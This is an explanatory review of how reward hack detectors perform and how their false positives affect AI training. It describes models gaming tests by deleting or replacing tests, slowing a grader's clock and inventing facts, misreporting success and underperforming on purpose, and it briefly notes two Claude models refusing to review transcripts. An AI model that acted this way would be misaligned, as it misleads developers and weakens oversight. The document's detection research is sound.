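On public benchmarks, good reward hack detectors catch most hacks while wrongly flagging 5% or less of honest work. But most of these benchmarks contain a much larger share of hacks than ordinary work by AI models does, and many of the hacks are blatant. Developers should therefore expect a larger share of flags to be wrong in practice.

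### Detection at a 5% false positive rate

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, was already using language models to look for cheating in its tests, but it had no reliably labelled transcripts to check these detectors against. In October 2025 it released MALT, a set of 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks.

METR looked for reward hacks by investigating unusual scores, searching for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", and having a language model classify some transcripts. People reviewed each hack before METR included it, and the process produced 103 examples. In one, a model that was supposed to speed up a training script skipped the training and submitted a link to the original model. Another 1,505 transcripts show misbehaviour that METR had asked for, mostly deliberate underperformance.

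People also confirmed that 1,014 transcripts were honest. METR presumed the remaining 8,229 were honest without reviewing them, and estimates that 6% of these labels are wrong. That would be about 490 transcripts, almost five times the number of known reward hacks, although some may contain other misbehaviour. A detector that made no mistakes could appear to have a false positive rate of about 6% on the unreviewed transcripts, so METR reported results only for the reviewed ones.

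Each detector was a language model that read a transcript in chunks and scored the evidence of cheating from 0 to 10. At a 5% false positive rate, the best detector caught 87% of the reward hacks. METR chose 5% because its staff could review roughly that share of transcripts during an evaluation. The detectors mostly gave scores of 0 or 10, so small changes to the threshold would often make little difference. One detector gave a 0 to a program that had made the grader's clock run 1,000 times too slowly, so no threshold could catch that hack without also flagging every honest transcript.

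Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 988 of the 1,014 confirmed honest transcripts behind the 5% figure. The same threshold might flag a higher or lower share of honest work by OpenAI's o3, which produced more of the reward hacks than any other model. METR also left out transcripts with other kinds of misbehaviour. When it included them, false positives rose because the detectors often flagged deliberate underperformance as reward hacking.

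A year later, Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated the test in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, using METR's prompt and several newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At a 5% false positive rate, the strongest detectors caught nearly all the reward hacks. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary of the study, reports that GPT-5 caught 98%. METR's result for GPT-5 was lower, possibly because METR tested it without its reasoning mode. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to review the transcripts.

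False alarms remained a problem even as detectors caught more hacks. OpenTools gives a ratio of 3,000 false alarms to 2,000 real catches, which means 60% of flags are false. A detector that caught 98% of hacks and wrongly flagged 5% of honest transcripts would produce this ratio if about 3% of transcripts contained hacks.

Hall and Thompson conclude that these detectors are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not for catching nearly every case. To estimate the base rate, a developer has to correct the share of transcripts flagged for both kinds of error:

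base rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

For the detector in the earlier worked example, the formula gives (5.85% − 5%) / (90% − 5%), or 1%, which is correct. But if the false positive rate on these rollouts were 4% instead of 5%, the same share of flags would mean that about 2.2% were hacks. When hacks are rare, the estimate therefore needs a very precise false positive rate. Even measuring that rate on 1,014 honest transcripts leaves a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points either way.

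### How much detectors differ

Quan and colleagues gave six language models the same instructions and 5,021 responses to classify. Each model estimated the probability that a response was a reward hack, and the researchers set the threshold at 50%. The table includes the AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen hack a higher score than a randomly chosen honest response. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

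| Detector | False positive rate | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 2.2% | 93.4% | 0.960 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 3.5% | 93.1% | 0.962 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6.2% | 86.1% | 0.890 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6.4% | 89.9% | 0.936 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (without MALT) | 9.4% | 91.7% | 0.960 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 35.3% | 75.3% | 0.817 |

Gemini and Grok have the same AUC, but Grok's false positive rate is four times as high. Although Grok did not classify the MALT transcripts, much of this gap probably comes from the threshold, since two models can rank responses equally well but score them differently. A developer who switched models but kept the old threshold could multiply the false alarms without noticing. GPT-5 Nano's scores were also too high overall, but its low AUC means a better threshold would solve only part of the problem.

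The detectors did worse on transcripts in which an agent used tools over many turns. For the four strongest models that classified all the responses, accuracy was 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points lower on MALT and TRACE, which contain such transcripts, than on the other data. This was mainly because they missed more hacks, with true positive rates 24.7 to 28.4 points lower, not because they raised more false alarms. The two datasets also differ from the others in their tasks, length and labels, so it isn't clear that tool use caused the difference. Quan and colleagues excluded transcripts longer than 32,000 tokens.

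### Cheap probes and what they learn

Running a large language model on every rollout is expensive, so some researchers have trained much smaller detectors. Jiang and colleagues tested their probe, combined with a check of the finished files, on 40,552 attempts at 315 programming problems not used in training. The combined detector's average AUC was 0.997 when they compared attempts at the same problem.

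Jiang and colleagues found that 0.9% of attempts were hacks when prompts did not encourage shortcuts. At that rate, 52% of the probe's flags would be wrong even if it caught every hack and wrongly flagged only 1% of honest attempts.

Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, trained a network with 14 million parameters on a laptop to detect reward hacks. They used Terminal Wrench, a collection of transcripts in which agents work through a command line and sometimes exploit flaws in the grading. At a 5% false positive rate, the detector caught 83% of hacks, compared with 71% for GPT-5.4 on the same test data. By a rough estimate, it cost one ten-thousandth as much per transcript as GPT-5.4.

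The detector depended heavily on what agents wrote about their actions. When the researchers removed this text and left only the commands and their output, the detector caught 8.5% of hacks at the same false positive rate. To catch 44%, it would have had to flag 29% of honest transcripts. A version trained without the text did somewhat better, catching 23% at a 5% false positive rate. The hacks it missed were mostly ordinary commands for looking through files, which honest agents use too.

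Terminal Wrench told agents to hack, then used a language model to remove references to these instructions from the transcripts. Some references survived and revealed which transcripts were hacks, such as an agent describing itself as an "authorized Red Team QA Agent". Belenky and colleagues discarded 1,246 of the 3,632 rewritten transcripts for this reason. The remaining hack transcripts had all been rewritten, while the honest ones had not, so the detector may partly have learned to recognise rewritten text. If so, it would catch fewer hacks in a real training run than the 83% suggests.

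### Three checks on the same programs

Gabor and colleagues compared held-out tests, file checks and language-model judges on the same programs, and reviewed the flagged cases by hand. Three coding agents wrote 435 programs for 145 clearly specified problems. The held-out tests flagged nine of the programs. Two were hacks, four were legitimate, and three used crude shortcuts, which Gabor and colleagues do not count as reward hacking.

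The held-out tests therefore wrongly flagged about 1% of legitimate programs, but four of their nine flags, or 44%, were on legitimate work. If flags on the crude shortcuts also count as wrong, the share of false alarms rises to 78%. The file check flagged the harmless deletions described earlier. It also flagged Gemini once for changing the test script, which Gabor and colleagues counted as a hack even though the final program was correct.

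Seven language models then judged the programs written by two of the agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Eighteen of these programs were for problems with ambiguous instructions or tests.

| Judge | Wrong flags, clear problems (290 programs) | Missed hacks, clear problems | Wrong flags, ambiguous problems (18 programs) | Missed hacks, ambiguous problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
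| GPT-4 Turbo | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

On clear problems, no judge wrongly flagged more than two of 290 programs, and the held-out tests added little to what the better judges found. The judges had an easy job, though, because they read a short problem and a finished program rather than a long record of an agent's actions. There were also only 12 hacks, too few to rank the better judges. People reviewed few of the programs that no detector had flagged, so the detectors may have missed more hacks than were counted.

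### Comparing transcripts in groups

A detector may recognise a hack more easily if it can see how other attempts went. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested this with TRACE, a set of 268 hacked and 249 honest transcripts. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the transcripts, with instructions to make the hacks subtle and to write honest transcripts that would take some thought to recognise as honest. Three software engineers reviewed them.

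The best detector, GPT-5.2, had an F1 score of 45% when it read transcripts one at a time and 63% when it read them in groups. F1 scores fall with both missed hacks and false alarms. Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms when it read transcripts one at a time, but it missed most of the hacks, so false alarms alone are not enough to judge a detector.

Most of the benefit came from increasing the group size from one to five. Stein, Brown and colleagues likewise point out in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* that judges reading one transcript at a time miss failures that are visible only across several.

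Comparing several attempts at the same problem would be convenient, since training algorithms often collect them anyway. But the detectors in TRACE identified the type of hack less accurately when hacks made up a larger share of the group being compared. They might therefore be less accurate late in a training run like the one by Wong and colleagues, where hacks came to outnumber correct answers.

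Groups without any hacks could cause the opposite problem, because a detector that compares the attempts might flag whichever honest one looks most unusual. If 1% of rollouts are hacks and they occur independently, about 85% of groups of 16 contain none. The mixed groups in TRACE were at most 90% honest, so they are a poor guide to how often these false alarms would happen.

### What detectors mistake for reward hacking

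Honest failures can look like hacks because the agent may report success or earn a high score without completing the task. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) built a test to tell the two apart. An agent had to match four orders with delivery records, and its visible score was the share of orders in its report that it had marked complete. The agent could cheat by dropping unfinished orders from the report or marking them complete without evidence. But an agent that recorded the wrong quantities by mistake could also get a perfect score.

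Kezendirane labelled each attempt by replaying the agent's actions, undoing any manipulation, and recalculating the score to see whether the manipulation had raised it. Sixty attempts by Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, included 14 attempted hacks and 35 honest failures. The table compares a detector prompt that contained a checklist of forbidden actions with one that contained separate questions about whether the agent had completed the task and whether it had manipulated the score.

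| Detector | Attempted hacks caught (of 14) | Honest failures flagged (of 35) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, checklist | 13 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, separate questions | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, checklist | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, separate questions | 9 | 1 |
| Two fixed rules | 14 | 1 |

Changing the small detector's prompt mostly traded false alarms for missed hacks. Giving it more evidence did not reliably help. When Kezendirane added a summary of what each action had changed, the checklist version flagged 20 honest failures instead of 10. Gemini separated hacks from honest failures better, but there were so few cases that its true false positive rate on those failures could be anywhere from about 1% to 15%.

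The fixed rules worked best because Kezendirane had written them for these two hacks. A third hack, which neither the rules nor the prompts mentioned, raised the average by adding extra orders and completing them. Gemini usually described this correctly but did not call it manipulation in any of 25 new cases. The small detector flagged all 25 and none of 25 similar honest attempts, but its explanations described things that had not happened. A reviewer who checked those explanations might well have dismissed every flag as a false positive.

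Ambiguous tasks also produce false alarms. Some of the problems used by Gabor and colleagues had several valid answers, but the tests accepted only one, so an agent could hardly pass without memorising the expected answer or changing the tests. GPT-5 wrongly flagged two of the 18 programs for ambiguous problems, compared with one of 290 for clear ones. Gabor and colleagues thought nearly all of its judgements on the ambiguous problems were defensible.

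Legitimate programs often contain code for special cases, such as an empty list, and this code can resemble an answer written for a particular test. Jiang and colleagues counted 150 attempts as shortcuts even though they passed the hidden tests, nearly all because the program combined a general solution with separate branches for the visible test inputs. Flagging such a program is a false alarm if the developer objects only to programs that fail to solve the problem, but not if the developer also objects to the branches.

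### Cases that people label differently

A detector's measured false positive rate is no more reliable than the labels used to calculate it. Jiang and colleagues at first had a language model judge only attempts that passed the visible tests or changed the test files. An audit found that this filter had missed many failed hacks, and a fuller review added 8,413, about a quarter of the final total. If a detector had correctly flagged these attempts, they would have counted as false positives under the original labels.

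The final labels are much better. Reviewers judged 305 attempts with help from a language model, without seeing the labels, and their verdicts matched 97.0% of the labels. That agreement is high enough to tell a strong detector from a weak one, but too low to show whether a detector wrongly flags 1% or 2% of honest attempts.

Some kinds of hack are harder to agree on than others. The engineers who reviewed TRACE rejected more transcripts in subjective categories, such as making code needlessly complex to satisfy a quality metric. When Deshpande and colleagues ran each detector three times, its verdicts agreed about 90% of the time, but only 70% of the time for manipulation of coding style. The three best detectors all flagged the same 3.5% of honest transcripts. The detectors may be making the same mistake, or some of those transcripts may be mislabeled.

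Benchmark designers often discard cases that reviewers disagree on. For *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), two experts reviewed possible examples of models exploiting loopholes in a task. An example was kept only if both experts agreed that it was a hack and there was a clearly honest response to the same request. This makes the labels more reliable but the test easier than real use. Even so, the 22 models tested generally showed a trade-off between missing misbehaviour and raising false alarms.

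### From benchmarks to training runs

On a benchmark, the share of flags that are false alarms depends on how many hacks the designers included. The table shows what would happen if METR's best detector kept its true positive rate of 87% and false positive rate of 5% on several sets of transcripts.

| Transcripts | Share that are hacks | False alarm share |
|---|---|---|
| TRACE | 52% | 5% |
| Test set of Jiang and colleagues | 20% | 19% |
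| MALT, confirmed hacks and honest work | 9% | 36% |
| Real coding sessions | 2% | 74% |
| Attempts without prompts that encourage hacking | 0.9% | 86% |

The 2% figure comes from *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), which found that about 2% of 8,600 coding sessions contained severe misrepresentation of success. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then announced that it had converted the tests. Such misrepresentation is not quite the same as reward hacking, since the agents were working for users and not for a score, but the figure gives an idea of how rare serious cheating can be in ordinary work.

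Hacks may also be getting rarer. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If a detector's true and false positive rates stayed the same, a larger share of its flags on these models would be wrong.

The true positive rate may be lower in real coding sessions, because benchmark hacks are often unusually obvious. In some tasks used by Jiang and colleagues, the model was told that its only goal was to make the program print "ALL PASS", "by any means necessary". It changed the test file in 98.2% of the hacks on those tasks. Most of the hacks in METR's MALT dataset arose without such encouragement, but METR found them partly through odd scores and suspicious words, so MALT probably underrepresents hacks that leave neither. If the detector in the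 table caught only 50% of hacks in the real coding sessions, its false alarm share there would rise from 74% to 83%.

A developer can't discard borderline cases during training, because the detector has to classify every rollout. Suppose 4% of rollouts are borderline and the detector flags half of them. That adds two flags per 100 rollouts, more than twice the number of clear hacks if the base rate is 0.9%. Someone has to decide what to do with those flags, whether or not they count as false positives.

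## What false positives do when a detector changes the training reward

When a flag automatically lowers a rollout's reward, false positives affect what the model learns rather than tiring reviewers, because no one has to check the flags. In training experiments, models have often learned well despite many random errors, and missed hacks have usually done more harm than false positives. False positives do the most damage when they repeatedly hit the same kind of honest work or when the penalty is large.

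### When honest work pays more than hacking

Suppose a model earns 1 point for passing a task's tests and 0 for failing them, and a flag reduces the reward to 0. A hack always passes the tests, while an honest attempt passes with probability s. As before, T is the detector's true positive rate and F is its false positive rate. A hack keeps its point only if the detector misses it, so it earns 1 − T on average. An honest attempt has to pass the tests and avoid a wrong flag, so it earns s(1 − F). Honest work therefore pays more when

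T > 1 − s(1 − F)

If honest attempts at a task succeed 35% of the time and the false positive rate is 5%, honest work earns an average of 0.35 × 0.95 = 0.33 points, so the detector has to catch more than about 67% of hacks to make hacking earn less. If honest attempts succeed only 5% of the time, they earn less than 0.05 points on average, and the detector has to catch more than 95%. METR's best detector caught 87% of hacks at this false positive rate, which would be enough for the first task but not the second.

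| Honest success rate | False positive rate | Average reward for honest work | True positive rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0% | 0.350 | 65.0% |
| 35% | 5% | 0.333 | 66.8% |
| 35% | 20% | 0.280 | 72.0% |
| 5% | 0% | 0.050 | 95.0% |
| 5% | 5% | 0.048 | 95.3% |
| 5% | 20% | 0.040 | 96.0% |

Task difficulty matters much more here than the false positive rate. On the harder task, catching one more hack in a hundred makes up for wrongly flagging 20 more honest attempts in a hundred. A developer who thought only about incentives would set a very low threshold for hard tasks.

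Wrong flags matter more if a flag subtracts a point instead of setting the reward to 0. An honest attempt that fails the tests can then end up below zero, so wrong flags on failed attempts count too. Honest work earns s − F on average, a hack still earns 1 − T, and honest work pays more when

T − F > 1 − s

Each extra percentage point of false positives now requires a full extra point of true positives to offset it. Also, if the false positive rate F is higher than the success rate s, honest work earns less on average than a useless answer that the detector doesn't flag. On the task with a 5% success rate, a 5% false positive rate reduces the average reward for an honest attempt to zero.

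### Random and systematic errors in a group of rollouts

The training algorithm that compares attempts at the same problem is called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It gives each attempt an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose six of 16 honest attempts are correct, and a flag sets the reward to 0. The table shows the advantages with no flags, with one random false positive, and with false positives on three correct attempts that share a style.

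| Wrong flags | Correct, not flagged | Correct, flagged | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.29 | – | −0.77 |
| One, at random | +1.48 | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| Three, all in one style | +2.08 | −0.48 | −0.48 |

When a detector wrongly flags a correct attempt, the update treats that attempt as a wrong answer. If the errors are random, the next wrong flag will probably fall on a different kind of solution. Over many groups of attempts, correct solutions still receive more reward on average than incorrect ones, so the model learns the same thing, but more slowly.

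Systematic errors don't average out in this way. If the detector always flags programs that handle special cases in separate branches, every update pushes the model away from that style and toward the alternatives. This may be harmless if another style works equally well. But if some problems can only be solved with such branches, every correct solution to them scores 0. All 16 attempts at such a problem then get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them.

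A detector would have the same 5% false positive rate whether it flagged a random 5% of honest work or everything in a style that makes up 5% of honest work.

Both kinds of detector error do more harm on hard problems. With a 5% success rate, about 44% of groups of 16 contain no correct attempt, and another 37% contain exactly one. If the detector wrongly flags that one attempt, the group provides no training signal. If the detector misses a hack in a group where nothing else succeeds, the hack gets an advantage of 3.87, three times that of each correct attempt in the table's first row.

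### Experiments with unreliable graders

Much of the evidence on training with errors concerns mistakes by the grader itself, which researchers often call a verifier. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of these mistakes. When a grader rejects a correct answer, the effect on the reward is the same as when a detector wrongly flags an honest success. Accepting a wrong answer is like missing a hack. (These papers use the opposite terms, so their "false negative" is a wrong rejection.)

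If the errors are random, theory predicts that the strength of the learning signal is proportional to

J = 1 − wrong rejection rate − wrong acceptance rate

For a detector, J equals T − F. A detector that catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 5% of honest work has a J of 0.85. The model should learn more slowly as J falls, learn nothing when J is zero, and get worse when J is negative. A positive J is much easier to achieve than T − F > 1 − s, the condition for subtracted penalties, because it compares correct answers with wrong ones. A model can choose to attempt a task honestly but can't guarantee a correct answer.

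In some experiments, training tolerated many random reward errors. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which the experimenters reversed the rewards on 40% of questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% with correct rewards. But the performance of Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, collapsed when they reversed 30%. In another study, reversing the rewards of 10% of individual attempts lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

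Wrong rejections seem to do less harm than wrong acceptances. In a programming experiment with J at 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were rejections and 14.6 when most were acceptances. Both kinds of error lowered the score, which was 20.8 with an accurate grader.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of systematic grading errors. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B to add several decimal numbers. Training with an accurate grader raised accuracy from about 20% to 90%. One faulty grader rejected every correct answer that contained a common formatting mark. The models stopped using the mark, then learned the arithmetic and reached a final accuracy similar to that with the accurate grader.

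Another grader rejected every correct answer written in English, and at first nearly all of Qwen's correct answers were in English. Qwen switched to Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. A model can therefore still learn a task despite a very high rate of wrong rejections, provided it can find a way to answer that the grader accepts. But developers who wanted answers in English would have a worse model, and they would not discover this from an arithmetic test. Changing the style of answer also doesn't help if the grader rejects everything on one subject.

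Systematically accepting wrong answers did much more damage. When the grader accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy on the sums fell below 1%. Using a perfect grader at every second step prevented the collapse, but using it at every tenth step did not.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) also found that models learn a judge's consistent biases. They added a bonus to a language-model judge's scores when answers contained features such as particular words or self-praise. Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, after 68 to 478 steps. It tended to do so sooner when the feature already accompanied good answers. On an instruction-following test, models trained with a bonus scored 23.7 to 27.3, compared with 33.3 for a model trained without one.

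False positives may also be concentrated on the hardest problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader that, without reference answers, rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. If a reward hacking detector behaved similarly, it could have a low average false positive rate and still wrongly flag a large share of the honest successes on the hardest problems, where such successes are rarest.

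Rechecking rejected answers can recover some of this loss. In one study, 38.5% of the 226,000 answers that a rule-based grader rejected were correct. When a small language model rechecked the rejections during training, the final score rose from 51.8 to 54.5, and each step took only 6% longer. A second detector could recheck flagged rollouts in the same way, although it would also clear some real hacks.

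All these results come from a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. The wrong answers in these experiments are also usually mistakes rather than hacks, which are strategies the model can repeat.

### Detectors in three training environments

Wong and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because their detectors had to recognise actual hacks during training. They built two environments for Qwen3-4B in addition to the programming one. In the medical environment, the model answers questions from patients who each suggest a diagnosis, which is wrong half the time. The model earns 1 point for agreeing with a doctor's reference answer, or half a point for a wrong answer that agrees with the patient, so the hack is to go along with the patient's mistake.

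In the biography environment, the model writes a paragraph about a famous person. The reward combines the number of facts, their accuracy and the quality of the writing, but it gives double weight to the number of facts, so the model can hack it by inventing facts.

The experimenters trained the model ten times in each setup, using different random seeds, because hacking can appear in one run and not in another. They counted a programming run as hacked if hacks outnumbered correct answers or if the share of correct answers fell below half its starting level.

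They aimed for a false positive rate of 5%, but the actual rate depended on which honest examples they used to set the threshold. They set the programming probe's threshold using honest examples from unrelated tasks. The table shows how the probe and two language-model judges performed on programs from the environment itself.

| Detector | Intended false positive rate | Measured false positive rate | True positive rate | T − F |
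|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, high threshold | 1% | 0.8% | 13% | 12% |
| Probe, standard threshold | 5% | 9.6% | 51% | 41% |
| Probe, low threshold | 10% | 39.7% | 88% | 48% |
| Qwen3 235B judge | 5% | 3.5% | 67% | 64% |
| Kimi K2.5 judge | 5% | 4.7% | 87% | 82% |

The low-threshold probe wrongly flagged four times as much honest work as intended. A developer who relied on the original validation data would not have known this.

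Because the penalty equalled the reward for a correct answer, honest work earned a higher average reward than hacking only if T − F was greater than 1 − s, where T is the share of hacks flagged, F is the share of honest answers flagged, and s is the share of problems the model solved honestly. The model solved about 35% of problems honestly when it began hacking, so T − F had to exceed 65 percentage points. The standard probe was well below this threshold and the Qwen judge was just below it. Most runs with either detector still ended in hacking. After training with the Qwen judge, the model solved 12.7% of test problems, barely more than before training.

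Initial error rates only partly explain the results. The GLM 5.1 judge had almost the same rates as the Qwen judge before training, but the model trained with it solved 19.4% of test problems. Models trained against a detector can learn to evade it, and the more capable judges lost less of their accuracy during training.

To separate the pattern of errors from their number, Wong and colleagues simulated detectors by reversing 10%, 30% or 50% of the true labels at random. With the 90% accurate version, hacking earned 0.8 points on average and honest work about 1.25. By the same calculation, hacking would earn 1.4 points with the 70% accurate version and honest work only 0.65. Yet both versions suppressed hacking and preserved the model's skill at least as well as real detectors that had been equally or more accurate before training. (The standard probe was 76% accurate and the Qwen judge 86%.)

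This is strong evidence that the pattern of errors can matter more than their number. It doesn't show how much of the harm came from wrong flags, because reversing labels at random adds missed hacks and wrong flags at the same rate.

### How hard to penalise, and whether to drop

In the programming environment, when Wong and colleagues tried to limit the harm to honest work by halving the penalty or using a high threshold, hacking emerged as if there were no detector. Across their settings, hacking was less frequent in runs where penalties made up a larger part of the reward, with a correlation of −0.65.

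Very large penalties caused a different failure. In one setup, the penalty rose with the probe's suspicion score, up to twice the reward for a correct answer, so even mildly suspicious honest work lost points. In 40% of these runs, the model stopped trying to solve the problems and produced useless or garbled programs. Nearly all the flags in one such run were on honest work. This is the second danger from the incentive calculation, in which honest attempts earn less than doing nothing. This failure was rare overall, occurring in 12 of 670 training runs, and two of those had a different cause.

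False positives can also damage the detector without any visible change in the model's answers. In one run with the low-threshold probe, no hacking occurred, so all of the probe's flags were wrong. It flagged about 60% of rollouts early in training and almost none by the end. But it had also become worse at detecting real hacks. When the experimenters tested it on known hacks from other runs, its true positive rate had fallen from 89% to 48%.

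Dropping flagged rollouts from the update avoided this damage to the probe, though some runs still developed hacking. When judges did the flagging, dropping worked no better than a penalty. Dropping also never teaches the model that the dropped behaviour is bad. Even when the experimenters used the true labels to drop every hack, four of ten runs ended in hacking.

The reason is that they counted a program as a hack only if it replaced the tests and also failed to solve the problem. Correct programs that unnecessarily replaced the tests stayed in the update, so the model kept learning to replace tests. Flagging such a program would have helped, even though it is a false positive by this definition. A detector that looks too sensitive against a narrow definition may therefore work better in training than one that matches the definition exactly.

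### Easier tasks and the effect on honest performance

Easier problems reduced hacking even without a detector. Wong and colleagues compared sets of programming problems that the model initially solved 20%, 38% and 49% of the time. Without a detector, all ten runs on the hardest set ended in hacking, compared with six of ten on the easiest, where hacking also started about 70 steps later. Training for twice as long barely changed the results on the easiest set, so the easier problems did more than delay hacking.

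The T − F a detector needs falls as the model's success rate rises, from 80% on the hardest set to 51% on the easiest. This can't explain the results of the runs with no detector, where a hack always has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt. Those results are probably due to the way training compares attempts within a group. A single hack has an advantage of 3.87 if all 15 other attempts fail, but only 0.88 if eight of them are correct, so the model learns much less from its first hacks when it is also succeeding honestly.

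The experimenters then combined several changes in the other two environments. In the medical one, they used easier questions, lowered the probe's threshold and dropped flagged rollouts instead of penalising them. At this threshold, the probe flagged 75% of hacks and 48% of honest responses in a test. Compared with training without a detector, hacking fell by 22.4 percentage points, to about the level of a model trained without the loophole. Honest performance fell by only 1.2 points. A stronger judge with similar changes worked as well, with no loss of performance.

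The detector did little harm even though it flagged 48% of honest work. Dropping flagged rollouts probably helped, since a wrong flag then only wastes a rollout. The easier questions also contributed, so the result does not show that such a high false positive rate would be tolerable by itself.

The biography results were less encouraging. The improved probe reduced hacking by only 9 points. The improved judge almost eliminated it, but honest performance did not fully recover. Average accuracy scores were 0.49 for models trained without the loophole, 0.11 for those that hacked freely, and 0.32 for those trained with the improved judge.

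### Confining what flagged rollouts teach

GRAFT, the gradient routing method from Ward and colleagues, confines what the model learns from flagged rollouts to a removable set of parameters. It leaves the reward unchanged, so a false positive does not train the model to avoid an honest style.

Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT on Qwen3-8B with an arithmetic puzzle that the model could hack in three ways. Their detector caught every case of one hack and none of the others. With a reward penalty, the model still hacked in about 26% of attempts. With GRAFT, it used the detectable hack in up to 38% of attempts during training. After the experimenters deleted the removable parameters, it hacked in 1.6% of attempts, and its solve rate was roughly 16 percentage points higher than before training.

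They also fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on recorded programming tasks, half of which contained hacks. The detector flagged only a fifth of the hacks. When prompted to hack, the model trained with GRAFT did so on none of 99 new tasks, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data did so on about 30%. Each method had only one training run, and without that prompt, GRAFT had no clear advantage.

In six simpler environments, the researchers flagged only a random 50%, 25% or 10% of detectable hacks. GRAFT led to less hacking than a penalty at every level, though it often left the model worse at the intended task.

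None of these experiments varied how much honest work the detector wrongly flagged, so GRAFT's tolerance of false positives has to be inferred. Its main benefit may be indirect, because if GRAFT works when a detector misses most hacks, developers can raise the threshold and flag far less honest work. The high-threshold probe in the programming environment caught only 13% of hacks, too few for a penalty to work, but it wrongly flagged just 0.8% of honest programs. GRAFT might be able to use such a detector, but that probe's misses probably follow a pattern, while the added misses in GRAFT's test were random.

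Random wrong flags should do little harm under GRAFT, because the permanent parameters can learn the same skills from other honest rollouts. If the detector flags a whole style of honest work, only the removable parameters learn from it, and the model may lose that style when the developers delete those parameters. GRAFT can lose useful skills even without wrong flags, because ordinary rollouts update both the permanent and the removable parameters. It also fails if the model hacks so often that there are no honest attempts to learn from. In one such case, a penalty did slightly better because it made honest work worth attempting.

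Flags that are accurate enough in a simple environment can also be too inaccurate for a realistic one. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* describes a related method that routes updates using a direction in the model's internal activations instead of labelled hacks. In an easy test, a direction meant to distinguish vampires from werewolves reduced hacking to zero, while a random direction left it at about 9%. The method did not work in realistic settings, where the directions did not separate hacks from honest solutions precisely enough.

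### Stopping a whole run

A developer can also use signs of hacking to end a training run. *EvalStop* proposes doing this automatically on cloud platforms where many customers train models on shared processors. The reward in these runs comes from a model that has learned what people like, and the model being trained can raise that reward without producing better answers. The platform therefore tests each model regularly on a separate evaluation. If the score falls a set number of times in a row, the platform stops the run, keeps the best saved version and gives the processors to other customers.

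In a simulation with 64 processors, this rule caught 99% of hacking runs and wrongly stopped 1.5% of healthy ones. Of all its stops, 2% were mistakes. Wasted computing fell by 22%, and jobs finished 9% sooner than under an ordinary scheduling method. The simulation also tested simpler rules, which stopped every run at a fixed point or when the training loss, a measure of error, levelled off. These rules either stopped 65% of healthy runs or missed more than half of the hacking ones.

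Automatic stopping would be useless to most customers if its false positive rate were 65%, meaning that it ended 65% of healthy runs early. A rule that checks a run repeatedly can easily reach such a rate. If it has a 1% chance of a false alarm at each of 100 independent checks, it will stop about 63% of healthy runs. Waiting for several falls in a row reduces this risk but lets hacking continue for longer.

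Hacking affected between 20% and 80% of the simulated runs. If only 1% of runs were hacking, the same error rates would make about 60% of the stops mistakes. When the best saved version is kept, each mistaken stop loses only the further progress the model would have made. The rule also depends on an evaluation whose score falls when the model hacks, which is easier to arrange in a simulator than in a real run.

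Another option is to look for hacking in the rollouts themselves. Wang and colleagues built a language-model agent that searches training logs for the point where hacking begins. According to Gupta and Joshi, it flagged all six runs in which the model had exploited the judge's bias. A developer would need to test the agent on many more healthy runs before letting it stop runs by itself, because those six successes don't show how often it would stop a healthy run.

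## How AI developers use detectors in their own training runs

OpenAI, Anthropic and Cursor have all described finding faulty tasks or reward rules during training and repairing them. An error-prone detector does less harm in this use, because a person looks at the evidence before anything changes. But the companies report few error rates, and they write more about hacks that detectors missed than about honest work that detectors flagged.

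### A detector on OpenAI's frontier run

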